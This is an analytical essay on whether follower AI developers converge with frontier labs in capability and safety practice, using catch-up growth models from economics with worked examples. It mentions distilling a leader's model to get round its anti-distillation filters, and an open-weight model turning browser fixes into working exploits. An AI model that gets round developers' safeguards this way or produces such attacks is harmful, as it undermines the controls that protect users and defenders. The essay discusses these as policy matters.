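# Whether AI developers that follow the frontier labs catch up with them in capability and in safety practice

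## Who the followers are and what catching up means

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A larger group reaches the same capability some months later, often at lower cost, partly because the leaders have already shown what works. Economists see the same pattern when poor countries adopt technology that rich ones have already developed. They call it catch-up growth, and it weakens as the gap shrinks. For AI, this pattern raises two questions. Can the followers keep improving once little remains to copy, or once the leaders block the copying? And do they adopt the leaders' safety practices along with their methods?

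A frontier developer, or leader, is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability yet reached. A fast follower is a developer that reaches a capability some months after a leader, largely by reproducing what the leader showed to be possible. The standard example of fast following is the development of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*.

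### The developers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any closed model in a comparison by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は*, a Japanese summary of the comparison. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied for first place with an earlier Fable model in results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which the newsletter The Code reprinted. Google's claim to be among the leaders is newer. Its *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives that model third place, with 61 points, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score.

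Eleven weeks earlier, Google would have been hard to call a leader. Its best model ranked tenth on that index in early September, behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and the flagship it had promised for June had still not appeared, as Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported. First place seldom lasts long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 17 changes of lead after OpenAI's GPT-4 lost the top spot in February 2024. The median model held the lead for about seven weeks.

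The table below lists nine followers. The November scores come from Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the September scores from The Code, and MiniMax's from Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis replaced its tests with harder ones between those dates, so a score can be compared only with the top score in the same row.

| Developer | Model | Score | Top score then | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
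| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | at least 61 | Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash | 33 | at least 61 | Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Z.ai, also called Zhipu (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 | at least 61 | Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling 2 Small | 31 | at least 61 | Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | 26 | at least 61 | Nov 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
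| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.3 | 48 | 53 | Sept 2026 | The Code |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8, largest version | 40 | 53 | Sept 2026 | The Code |
| MiniMax (China) | M3 | 44 | 60 | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 175 days behind at release | – | 2026 | HeadTopics |

Some of these placings are less certain than others. Meta in September was closer to the top than to most of the companies listed with it, and a stricter or looser reading of "near the highest capability" would change its placing. The Amazon figure, unlike the rest, is the number of days since a closed model had first reached Ergo's score. The list also leaves out several companies in the same group, including Tencent, whose Hy4 scored 35 in November, and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) counted SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai within single digits of first place.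 The followers therefore include American and European companies as well as Chinese ones.

An overall score also hides considerable differences between skills. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported that no model led all nine tests when Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, with 67%. But it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, against 68% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and it trailed that model by 12 points overall. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash narrowly beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon on a test of whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. Because a company can lead in one skill and trail in another, "follower" here refers to its general level.

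### Weights, compute and training

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers, and customers send their requests there. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer publishes its data and code. The developer usually doesn't publish them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes Mozilla's count of 16 notable open releases. None came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

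"Anyone can run" also needs qualification, because most people who could download Moonshot's Kimi K3 could not run it at home. The file takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends using 64 or more specialised chips to serve the model. A cloud company could run it for them.

Whether a developer releases open-weight models is a separate question from whether it follows the frontier labs. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed but also publish open-weight ones, gpt-oss and Gemma, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* notes. Not all Chinese developers are open-weight followers. The newsletter Interconnects calls ByteDance China's only closed frontier lab.

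Many followers have far less compute (the processing power used for experiments, training and serving models) than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Most of a developer's compute goes on experiments rather than the final training run, so a company that can skip failed experiments saves a lot of compute. But a developer can be a follower without being short of compute. Meta and Amazon, for example, own some of the world's largest data centres.

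Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents and acquires most of its general knowledge. Post-training shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Developers show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Much of a model's skill at reasoning, using software and refusing harmful requests comes from post-training. A follower can be closer to the frontier in one stage than in the other. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi judged Moonshot's model closer to the leaders in post-training than in pretraining.

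### Four routes of imitation

Published research is the most open of the routes. A follower can read how a method works in a paper or technical report and then build it. Leaders can do the same with followers' papers. DeepSeek has published a technique that reduces the memory a running model needs (MLA) and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute (GRPO), and OpenAI and Google are free to use both. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copying methods does much to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

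Researchers who change employers also bring knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which papers rarely report. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and Epoch AI gives the example of researchers who moved from OpenAI to Mistral. Researchers in China change employers about as freely as those in the United States, according to accounts Interconnects gathered on a tour of Chinese companies. But higher pay attracts staff to the leading labs. Epoch AI puts early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic at around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

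Followers also benefit from knowing that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which several runners broke soon after the first. A developer that knows a method exists can put effort into finding it without the risk that there is nothing to find. Within months of o1's release, several companies built reasoning models, some with several times less training compute. Earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Interconnects suggests that Chinese companies are especially well staffed for problems that already have a proof of concept elsewhere.

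Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers. It needs only an account, or many accounts, and no access to the leader's weights. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the model's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Both could be partly right, since a developer can use all four routes at once and also do original work.

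Imitation also takes time. A follower that understood a leader's new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it. Epoch AI supposes this might take three months, and the leader would make progress in the meantime.

### Three meanings of convergence

The claim that followers are "converging" with leaders may mean any of three things. Convergence in level means that the follower reaches the leader's capability. Convergence in growth means that the follower improves as fast as the leader but stays the same distance behind. Convergence in practice means that the follower comes to handle safety as the leader does.

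If a leader's model scores 150 on some capability scale, a follower's scores 142, and both gain 2 points a month, the follower is where the leader was four months ago. A year later the leader scores 174 and the follower 166. They have converged in growth rate, but the gap in level is still 8 points. These sizes are realistic, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its capability index, for the first part of 2026. Interconnects calls this condition of open models "perpetual catch-up".

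The follower would have to improve faster than the leader for a while to converge in level. At 3 points a month, it would catch up after eight months, when both would score 166.

Suppose that the leader tests whether each new model can help with biological weapons and publishes the results, while the follower does neither. None of the numbers above change, so the follower can keep pace or draw level without ever running the test. A developer that gains only 1 point a month, and so falls further behind, can still copy the leader's whole testing programme.

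The example also shows why two measures of distance can give different results. The time lag is the number of months since a leader reached the follower's present capability. The level gap is the difference or ratio between their capabilities at one moment. If both companies double their pace to 4 points a month, the follower's time lag falls to two months if it stays 8 points behind, but its level gap grows to 16 points if it stays four months behind. A claim that a follower is "closing the gap" could therefore be true on one measure and false on the other. thezvi makes much the same point about Kimi K3, saying that it is fewer months behind than before but that more progress now happens in each month.

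### The safety practices at issue

Seven practices matter for the question of whether followers converge in practice:

- A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.
- Dangerous-capability evaluations are tests of whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- Published test reports, often under the name of system cards, set out what the developer tested before release and what it found.
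- Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on use and removal of hazardous training data.
- In outside testing, a government institute or another independent body examines the model, preferably before release.
- Protection of weights means security against theft of the file, by hackers or by insiders.
- In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a few selected users first and widens access later.

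Claude Fable 5 is an example of safeguards in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes its filters for requests that touch on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model answers instead. The distillation filter differs a little from the others because it protects Anthropic's lead at least as directly as it protects the public.

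Several of these practices work differently, or stop working, once a developer publishes weights. A filter on the developer's servers doesn't affect copies on other people's machines, and protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. Staged release is still possible in a limited form. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. A gap like this gives a developer a short time to change its mind. Outside testing becomes easier after the weights are released, because testers don't need anyone's permission. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, has examined DeepSeek's models, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

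An open-weight developer could take safety seriously and still adopt different practices from Anthropic's. It would have to rely more on evaluating models before release, removing hazardous training data, and being willing to withhold some models. A company can also publish a safety policy without following it, so an outsider can't infer much from the policy about what the company will do when a test finds a dangerous capability.

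### Why it matters

When a leader first finds a dangerous skill in a model, it can restrict access and warn the people whose systems are at risk. Those people have time to prepare until a follower releases a model with the same skill and weaker controls. The end of that period is easiest to see in cyberattacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the corrected browser reached its users, at roughly $1,000 per attack. Closed models had reached GLM-5.3's general level of cyber skill six to seven months earlier, so defenders had about that long to prepare.

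How followers improve also affects what leaders could achieve by slowing down. If followers improve mainly by copying, a pause by the leaders would eventually slow them too, as they ran out of advances to copy. In the example above, a follower 8 points behind would have at most four months of easy progress left, and probably more months of slower progress as less remained to copy. If followers can innovate, they would pass the paused leader, and the safety of the strongest models would then depend on those followers' safety practices.

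## The view that followers settle at a steady distance behind

A follower that improves mostly by copying could catch up with the leader, stall, or keep improving at the leader's pace from some distance behind. Economists have studied the same problem for countries since the early 1950s, and their simplest models predict the third outcome. A follower speeds up when it falls further behind, because it has more to copy, and slows down as it gets closer, because it has less. It settles at the distance where it improves exactly as fast as the leader. The "perpetual catch-up" that Interconnects describes among open models would be this steady state.

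### Where the theory comes from

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, an early and influential history of European industry, Gerschenkron (1962) argued that Marx was half right to say that an advanced country shows a backward one its future. Germany broadly followed England's path, but countries that industrialised late often did so at a different speed and in a different way.

Fishlow (2003), in a review also titled *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, sets out the argument as four hypotheses. The further behind a country was, the more it relied on borrowed technology, large plants and heavy machinery, and the more it needed some institution to substitute for what it lacked. Large banks supplied the capital in Germany, while the state had to do so in Russia, which was further behind. Where the substitute worked, industry grew in a sudden spurt. One of Fishlow's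 criticisms is that the many countries where development failed are not central to the theory.

Gerschenkron's spurt also has to end somewhere, and Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, offered two equations the theory needed to describe this. They compared the technology an economy uses with the technology it would use if every known technique spread instantly, and they assumed that the second grows at a constant rate. They were interested in education. American farmers with more schooling had adopted new methods sooner, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because those farmers could better tell promising ideas from unpromising ones.

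In their first model, practice trails knowledge by a fixed number of years, and education shortens the lag. They weren't satisfied with it, because they expected people to adopt unused techniques faster when those techniques were more profitable, and they didn't expect extra education to shorten the lag immediately. In their second model, practice improves at a speed proportional to the gap between knowledge and practice. The formula below is a version of the second model.

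### The simple case

Let F be the leader's capability and A the follower's. F grows at the rate g. The follower improves in two ways. Its own inventions would make it grow at the own innovation rate i even with nothing to copy, and it absorbs part of the gap by copying, at the imitation rate φ:

dA/dt = iA + φ(F − A)

The left side is the speed at which A rises. When i = 0, the equation is Nelson and Phelps's second model, except that the frontier is a rival's product instead of a stock of known techniques.

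Dividing by A turns the right side into the follower's growth rate, i + φ(F/A − 1). This equals g when F/A is 1 + (g − i)/φ, so the follower settles at the ratio

A/F = φ/(φ + g − i)

The time lag follows from the ratio. A leader that grows at the rate g was, some time ago, at a fraction e^(−g × lag) of its present level. Setting that fraction equal to A/F gives

lag = (1/g) · ln(1 + (g − i)/φ)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

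The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates from any developer's record. All rates are per year. A g of 2.3 means that the frontier doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. Capability here must be a quantity that grows by multiplication, such as the length of the tasks a model can finish. On an index where progress adds a steady number of points each month, a constant ratio between A and F appears as a constant gap in points.

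| Case | g | φ | i | Follower's level as a share of the leader's | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying alone | 2.3 | 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 4.0 months |
| Half as much copying, plus own innovation | 2.3 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.47 | 4.0 months |
| Copying largely blocked | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 9.0 months |
| Copying largely blocked, plus own innovation | 2.3 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.30 | 6.2 months |
| Copying alone, frontier twice as fast | 4.6 | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.1 months |
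| No copying | 2.3 | 0 | below 2.3 | falls towards 0 | grows without limit |

In the top two rows, a company that only copies and one that copies half as fast but also invents at half the leader's pace both end up four months behind. While conditions stay the same, measuring a follower's lag can't show which of these methods it uses.

A shock could keep followers from settling at a steady distance. If copying ended completely, the company that only copies would stop improving, and its lag would grow by a month every month. The company with its own inventions would keep improving at half the leader's rate, so its lag would grow by half a month every month and reach ten months after a year.

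Now suppose instead that the leader stops and copying continues. The pure copier closes half of the remaining gap about every four months. It reaches 93% of the leader's level after a year and never passes it. The other company draws level after slightly less than six months and keeps improving, although the formula no longer applies from that point because the copying term would turn negative. Of two followers with the same lag, one could therefore overtake a paused leader while the other could not, depending on i, which can't be inferred from the lag.

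A partial block is more likely, and it would slow the follower's growth only temporarily but leave it further behind. If φ falls from 2 to 0.5 for the pure copier, its growth drops at once from 2.3 to about 0.58 a year. Growth then recovers because the leader keeps advancing, which gives the follower more to copy. It reaches 1.06 a year after three months, 1.51 after six months and 2.05 after a year, and eventually returns to 2.3. The lag rises from 4.0 months to 5.9, 7.2 and 8.5 at the same three points, and eventually settles at 9.0 months. So a bad half-year after a block wouldn't prove that the follower had stalled permanently, nor would a recovery prove that it had learned to innovate.

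If the whole field speeds up, the effect on followers depends on which of the two Nelson–Phelps models is right. In the first, a follower that was four months and 8 points behind when the leader gained 2 points a month would still be four months behind at 4 points a month, so the gap would widen to 16 points. In the second, doubling g from 2.3 to 4.6 shortens the pure copier's lag from 4.0 months to 3.1 but lowers its relative level from 0.47 to 0.30. The same follower would end up about 12.5 points behind. The AI tools that speed up invention might also speed up copying. If φ doubles along with g, the lag halves to 2.0 months and the gap stays at 8 points.

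Nelson and Phelps also found in their second model that the return to education rises with the pace of the frontier. The same holds here for anything that raises φ, such as hiring people who are good at absorbing other labs' work. For a pure copier, a 10% rise in φ lifts the long-run level by about 5% when g is 2.3 and by about 7% when g is 4.6. If the frontier stands still, a higher φ only gets the follower to the same level sooner.

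### When developers choose how much to copy

So far φ and i have been fixed, but a company chooses how much to spend on each, and its choice should depend on how much is left to copy. In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995) built a model in which copying is cheaper than innovation only "over some range". Copying costs tend to rise, which slows the followers. They also argued, in terms leading AI companies would recognise, that where intellectual property rights are poorly defined, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy.

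Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2012), in *Catch-Up and Fall-Back Through Innovation and Imitation*, went further and let everyone choose. Their agents can stand for countries or firms. An agent with productivity z produces Bz, where B is a constant that at first is the same for all, and it divides this output between consumption, innovation and imitation. It values consumption now and later, and discounts later consumption at the rate r. With B = 1, spending a share γ of output on innovation adds σγ to the agent's growth rate, whoever it is and wherever it stands. Spending a share s on imitation adds s·D(x), where x is the agent's productivity divided by the frontier's. D is the catch-up function:

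D(x) = (c/m)(1 − x^m)

c sets how productive copying is in general, and m sets how that productivity changes with distance. At the frontier, x is 1, and D is zero because nobody is left to copy. Setting m to −1 gives the Nelson–Phelps formula again, with φ equal to c·s and i equal to σγ.

Each unit spent on innovation returns σ and each unit spent on copying returns D(x), so an agent puts its whole growth budget into whichever activity returns more. Since D(x) falls as an agent approaches the frontier, agents only copy below a single threshold, x* = (1 − mσ/c)^(1/m), and only innovate above it.

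With m = 1, B = 1, σ = 1, c = 2 and r = 0.5, the return on copying is 2(1 − x), which exceeds the return on innovation when x is below 0.50. The leader spends half its output on innovation and grows at 0.5 a year. An agent that starts at x = 0.60 faces the same return on innovation as the leader and makes the same choice, so it stays at 0.60. Every agent that starts below 0.50 ends up at 0.36, where it spends 39% of its output on copying and also grows at 0.5 a year.

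An agent that starts at 0.45 is already ahead of the point where imitators settle, but it does not stay there. Holding its position would take 45% of its output instead of 39%. Being near the frontier also makes all its later copying less productive, and an agent that looks ahead takes this into account. In the example, the effect is the same as if imitators at their resting point discounted the benefits of a higher position at 0.78 a year instead of 0.5. So the agent spends less, consumes more for a while, and drifts back to where copying is easier. Benhabib and colleagues call this falling back, and suggest it as a possible reason why Portugal and Italy, which had grown rich partly by catching up, later grew more slowly than the United States.

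Small initial differences can therefore have large effects. If two agents are otherwise identical, one that starts at 0.51 keeps its position, while one that starts at 0.49 falls to 0.36.

Restrictions on copying, which lower c, also work differently once agents can choose between copying and innovating. If c falls from 2 to 1.6, the threshold drops to about 0.38. An imitator that had settled at 0.36 is still below it, so it keeps copying and falls to 0.26. If c falls to 1.5 instead, the threshold drops to 0.33. The same imitator now earns more by innovating, so it switches and stays at 0.36. With these numbers, the stricter restriction leaves the follower closer to the leader than the milder one does. But this result rests on the demanding assumption that an agent that has only ever copied can innovate as productively as the leader from the day it switches.

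Benhabib and colleagues also worked out what happens when innovation and copying become more productive by the same factor, as they might if AI tools sped up all research. The threshold doesn't move, and imitators settle at a lower level relative to the frontier even though they spend more on copying. If σ and c both double in the example, their level drops from 0.36 to 0.32, but their time lag shrinks from about 25 months to nine because the frontier moves three times as fast. The simple formula also gave a shorter lag and a lower relative level when g alone doubled.

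### Followers that lose touch

A steady distance depends on copying getting easier without limit as the follower falls further behind. This happens when m = −1, so a follower that falls far enough behind always gains enough from copying to keep pace with the frontier. When m = 1, the gain from copying can't exceed c, however much there is to copy.

In the simple case with φ = 2, i = 0 and g = 2.3, the follower settled four months behind. If the copying term φ(F/A − 1) is replaced with φ(1 − A/F), which is the m = 1 version, the follower can never grow faster than 2 a year. The leader grows at 2.3, so the follower keeps falling further behind. The two terms are almost equal close to the frontier, and the difference between them grows with distance.

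It isn't clear whether the version with a limit or the one without suits AI better. A technique that helps only in very large training runs is of little use to a company that can't afford such runs, which favours the version with a limit. But a company that is far behind can also do much of its catching up with published papers and other developers' open-weight models, which favours the version without one.

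The problem is less severe when agents can choose how much to spend on copying. Benhabib and colleagues found that when all agents have the same B, which can stand for population or some other fixed advantage of size, imitators spend enough on copying to keep up even with m above zero. When B differs, some imitators don't spend enough to keep up. In the example, an agent with less than half the leader's B would still grow, but its level relative to the leader's would shrink towards zero. With m below zero, this doesn't happen to any agent, however small its B.

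Stokey (2012), in *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, reached a similar split in a different way. In the model, technology flows into a country faster when the gap is larger, when its people are better educated and when its barriers to foreign technology are lower. People also learn faster where the technology is better, so a country that is too far behind can lack both the skilled people it needs to copy technology and the technology it needs to train them. Such a country stagnates at a minimum level that doesn't depend on the frontier. A country that starts closer and has low barriers eventually grows at the frontier's rate, with a constant gap between them. Raising the barriers later can push it out of that state.

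Some countries have gained on the leader and others have not. Stokey looked at 61 countries that had reached an income of $4,000 per person by 2008. The later a country had reached $2,000, the fewer years it generally needed to double that, as Gerschenkron would have expected. Stokey points out that this comparison is biased because it leaves out countries that reached $2,000 late and then grew too slowly to reach $4,000 by 2008. But in a wider set of 104 countries, few gained on the United States between 1960 and 2008, and those that did were almost all in Europe or East Asia.

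*Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* likewise found strong evidence that technology spreads from leading countries to lagging ones, but productivity did not fully converge even in the long run. The study attributed the remaining differences to geography and institutions.

Rankings of AI developers have the same bias as Stokey's first comparison. They leave out companies that, for example, fell far behind the frontier two years ago or stopped training large models. The followers that remain will tend to seem to stay a steady distance behind, whether or not most companies that set out to follow do.

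### How far the theory carries over to AI companies

Growth theory was developed to explain countries, and several of its assumptions fit AI companies badly. The most basic is that followers can see the frontier they are trying to copy. Nelson and Phelps treat the frontier as a stock of knowledge open to anyone able to use it, and Stokey treats technology as a public input. An AI developer can keep a method secret or use a model internally before releasing it, so followers can copy only the visible part of the frontier. If a leader uses each new model for three months before releasing it, a follower four months behind the released model is seven months behind the leader's newest one.

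AI also differs from Stokey's examples in who controls the barriers. Her examples are tariffs, internal taxes and controls on capital and currency, which a country imposes on itself and can lift. In AI, the leader puts up many of the barriers, such as Anthropic's filter against distillation, and can raise them when a follower comes too close. If leaders do respond this way, φ falls as the lag shrinks instead of staying constant, and followers would settle further behind than their record from before leaders raised the barriers suggests.

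Compute also makes the comparison harder. Economists count ideas as technology because any number of companies can use the same idea at once, and they count machines such as chips as capital because only one company can use a given machine at a time. Nelson and Phelps kept technology and capital separate in their equations. Suppose that capability depends on compute multiplied by the efficiency of a developer's methods, and that this product grows tenfold a year at the frontier. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be a year behind even if it could copy every method for free on the day it was invented.

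Yet Epoch AI found that open models lagged by only four months on average, and some of their makers have less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute. Followers benefit from skipping the leader's failed experiments, and also from distillation, which means training on the answers of the leader's model. Those answers are the product of the leader's training run, so the follower gets some of the benefit of chips it doesn't own. This makes the line between technology, which a follower can copy, and capital, which it has to buy, much less clear than it is for steel mills. Distillation could also be a large part of why the measured lag is only four months, and a leader can obstruct it.

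Ideas can also flow from followers to leaders, as with DeepSeek's published methods, but the formulas above leave out this effect. If half of the innovation rate of the follower with φ = 0.5 and i = 1.15 is added to the leader's growth, the leader grows at about 2.9 a year instead of 2.3. The follower's lag stays at 6.2 months, but its level relative to the leader falls from 0.30 to 0.22. A follower that publishes its methods may therefore be making the leader's level harder to reach.

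Followers also learn from one another. Benhabib and colleagues mention other models in which an agent copies whichever more productive agent it happens to meet, not only the one at the frontier. This describes the developers of open-weight models fairly well, since each can examine what the others release. It suggests that a leader acting alone could lower φ by less than it hoped, because once one follower has worked out a method and published it, the others can learn it without the leader.

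There is also no permanent leader of the kind these models contain, since first place changes hands so often. F is better understood as the highest level any company has reached so far, and a company that sets it one month can be behind it the next. Such a company has to copy and innovate at the same time. In the model by Benhabib and colleagues, agents do both only at the exact threshold, because each extra unit spent on an activity is as productive as the last. If returns diminished, as they probably do in a real laboratory, most companies would do some of each, and the balance would shift gradually around the threshold.

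Falling back is perhaps where the comparison between countries and AI companies is weakest. A country at 36% of the frontier still feeds and houses its people and may be content to stay there, but a company with a model at 36% of the frontier has to find customers who prefer it to the leader's. There may be many such customers if the model is cheap enough or if they want weights they can run themselves. Staying some way behind then makes sense, but not if nearly all the money goes to the best model. A company with patient investors might also accept years of losses to close the gap, which few governments could ask of their voters.

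The time followers take to settle is also a problem. In the example of the partial block, the follower needed more than a year to come close to its new resting point. A long-run average is meaningful for countries because they can keep the same institutions for decades. In AI, the pace of the frontier, the export rules and a company's research staff can all change within a year. Followers may spend most of their time moving between resting points, and an average lag would then mix several of these transitions.

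In Benhabib and colleagues' model, an agent can switch from copying to innovating as soon as innovating becomes worthwhile, at no cost and with the leader's skill. But real companies have already hired people, formed habits and raised money for one or the other. Some economists think that countries that imitate for too long get trapped in that strategy.

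## The view that followers stall unless they change how they work

A developer that copies knows what result it is aiming for, so its managers can set a deadline, put large teams on known problems and judge people by how soon they get the result. When a developer tries to invent something, its managers don't know which projects will work. They have to choose between untried ideas, fund many that fail, and work out early whose judgement to trust. Habits that make a company fast at copying could therefore make it bad at inventing, and each successful copy gives it another reason to keep them. Such a follower would get close to the leader and then stay there, although a company organised differently could have started from the same position and gone further.

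### Three premises about copying and inventing

*Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti, 2006) models this problem for countries. Firms in the model both adopt technology from the world frontier and innovate, and a country can organise them in two ways. Under an investment-based strategy, it relies on long-standing firms and managers and invests heavily. Under an innovation-based strategy, it invests less, has younger firms and replaces managers who do badly.

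In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2002) derived the choice between these strategies from three premises. The first is that established firms and experienced managers can invest more, partly because they can spend past profits where a newcomer would have to borrow. The second is that copying a well-established technology takes little managerial skill. The third is that inventing takes a lot of skill, so a country that wants to invent has to select its best managers and dismiss the others.

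A country far from the frontier gets most of its growth from copying, so it loses little by keeping a mediocre manager who has money to invest. Closer to the frontier, less remains to copy and firms have to build on their own knowledge, so keeping the same manager does much more harm to growth.

Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Acemoglu and colleagues admitted that they had no direct evidence for it, but thought it plausible and consistent with historical accounts. *Innovation Strategy and Economic Development* later tested a related claim on companies, using the wording of their financial reports to judge whether each one mainly innovated or mainly adopted. Innovating companies were more productive overall, but companies far from the frontier grew faster if they adopted. This evidence is useful because it concerns companies instead of countries, but the companies chose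 their own strategies, so the choice may reflect how well they were already doing.

### How a follower gets stuck

Let a be the follower's capability divided by the leader's, which the previous section wrote as A/F. The follower's capability in the next period comes partly from what it takes from the frontier and partly from what it builds on its own knowledge. Dividing by the leader's next level gives a straight line:

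next a = α + βa

Here α measures what the follower takes from the frontier and β measures how well it builds on what it already knows, both after allowing for the frontier's growth. Imitation has the larger α because established firms invest more. Innovation has the larger β because better people are in charge. Aghion and Bircan (2017), in *The Middle Income Trap from a Schumpeterian Perspective*, draw the two strategies as two such lines. Suppose they are

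imitation: next a = 0.5 + 0.3a

innovation: next a = 0.3 + 0.7a

These numbers are illustrative. The lines cross at a = 0.5, where both strategies take the follower to 0.65. Imitation gets the follower further in one period when a is below 0.5, and innovation does when a is above it. The table shows three companies over time, each starting at a fifth of the leader's level.

| Period | Always imitates | Switches once past 0.5 | Always innovates |
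|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Long run | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |

The company that always imitates keeps gaining on the leader after it passes 0.5, and in period 2 it is only 0.02 behind the company that switched. Its managers would find it hard to justify a major change in how it works at that point. By the time it has visibly stopped gaining on the leader, the company that switched is far ahead.

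An imitator that has stalled at 0.71 still improves as fast as the leader, as it would at the steady distance described in the previous section, but here it could close the remaining gap by changing strategy. Its growth rate alone isn't enough to tell whether it has that option.

As in the model by Benhabib and colleagues, a partial block on copying lowers the switching point. If both strategies take a fifth less from the frontier, the switching point here falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the imitator ends at 0.57 and the innovator at 0.80.

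Acemoglu and colleagues argue that a country may fail to switch strategies, even when it would benefit, because of the firms that did well under the old one. A poor country may have good reason to subsidise investment or limit competition, because firms don't capture all the benefits of their own investment and would otherwise invest too little. But these policies enrich the established firms, which can then pay politicians to keep the policies. In South Korea, courts convicted the heads of Samsung, Daewoo and Jinro of bribing two former presidents, and all three received pardons in 1997.

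### Europe, Japan and the middle-income trap

After the Second World War, French planners set targets for industry and Italy relied heavily on state-owned companies. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, Frey (2025) argues that such coordination helped western Europe catch up while progress was predictable. It worked badly once computers made progress fast and uncertain, and southern Europe went through what many call two lost decades.

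Japan did more than catch up. By 1980 its car workers were 17% more productive than American ones. About two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes, and the keiretsu, groups of closely linked companies, were well suited to refining a known product. In Frey's account, Japan stalled when the centre of innovation moved to software. An AI follower might similarly match or even beat the leaders until the field changes direction, and only then fall behind.

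Some Latin American countries also stopped catching up partway. Brazil's output per worker rose from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 35% by the mid-1970s, and Mexico's rose from 33% to 63% by 1981, but neither rose further. Hong Kong and Singapore went from 17% and 20% of American output per person in 1960 to 70% and 73% in 2000, overtaking Brazil and Mexico. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that protection from competition explains the difference. The comparison supports their theory, though two port cities may not be a fair standard for Brazil.

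A slowdown doesn't by itself prove that a country was badly organised. The Irish Times' *Dealing with the era of slow growth* (2024) treats the post-war boom in continental Europe and Japan as a one-off. Since 1950, output per person has risen 299% in the United States, 375% in France, 501% in Germany and 1,220% in Japan, so Japan's level relative to America's more than tripled. After growing that much, a country that had copied most of what it could would slow down even if its institutions were perfect. Theories about followers also can't explain why productivity growth fell in America too.

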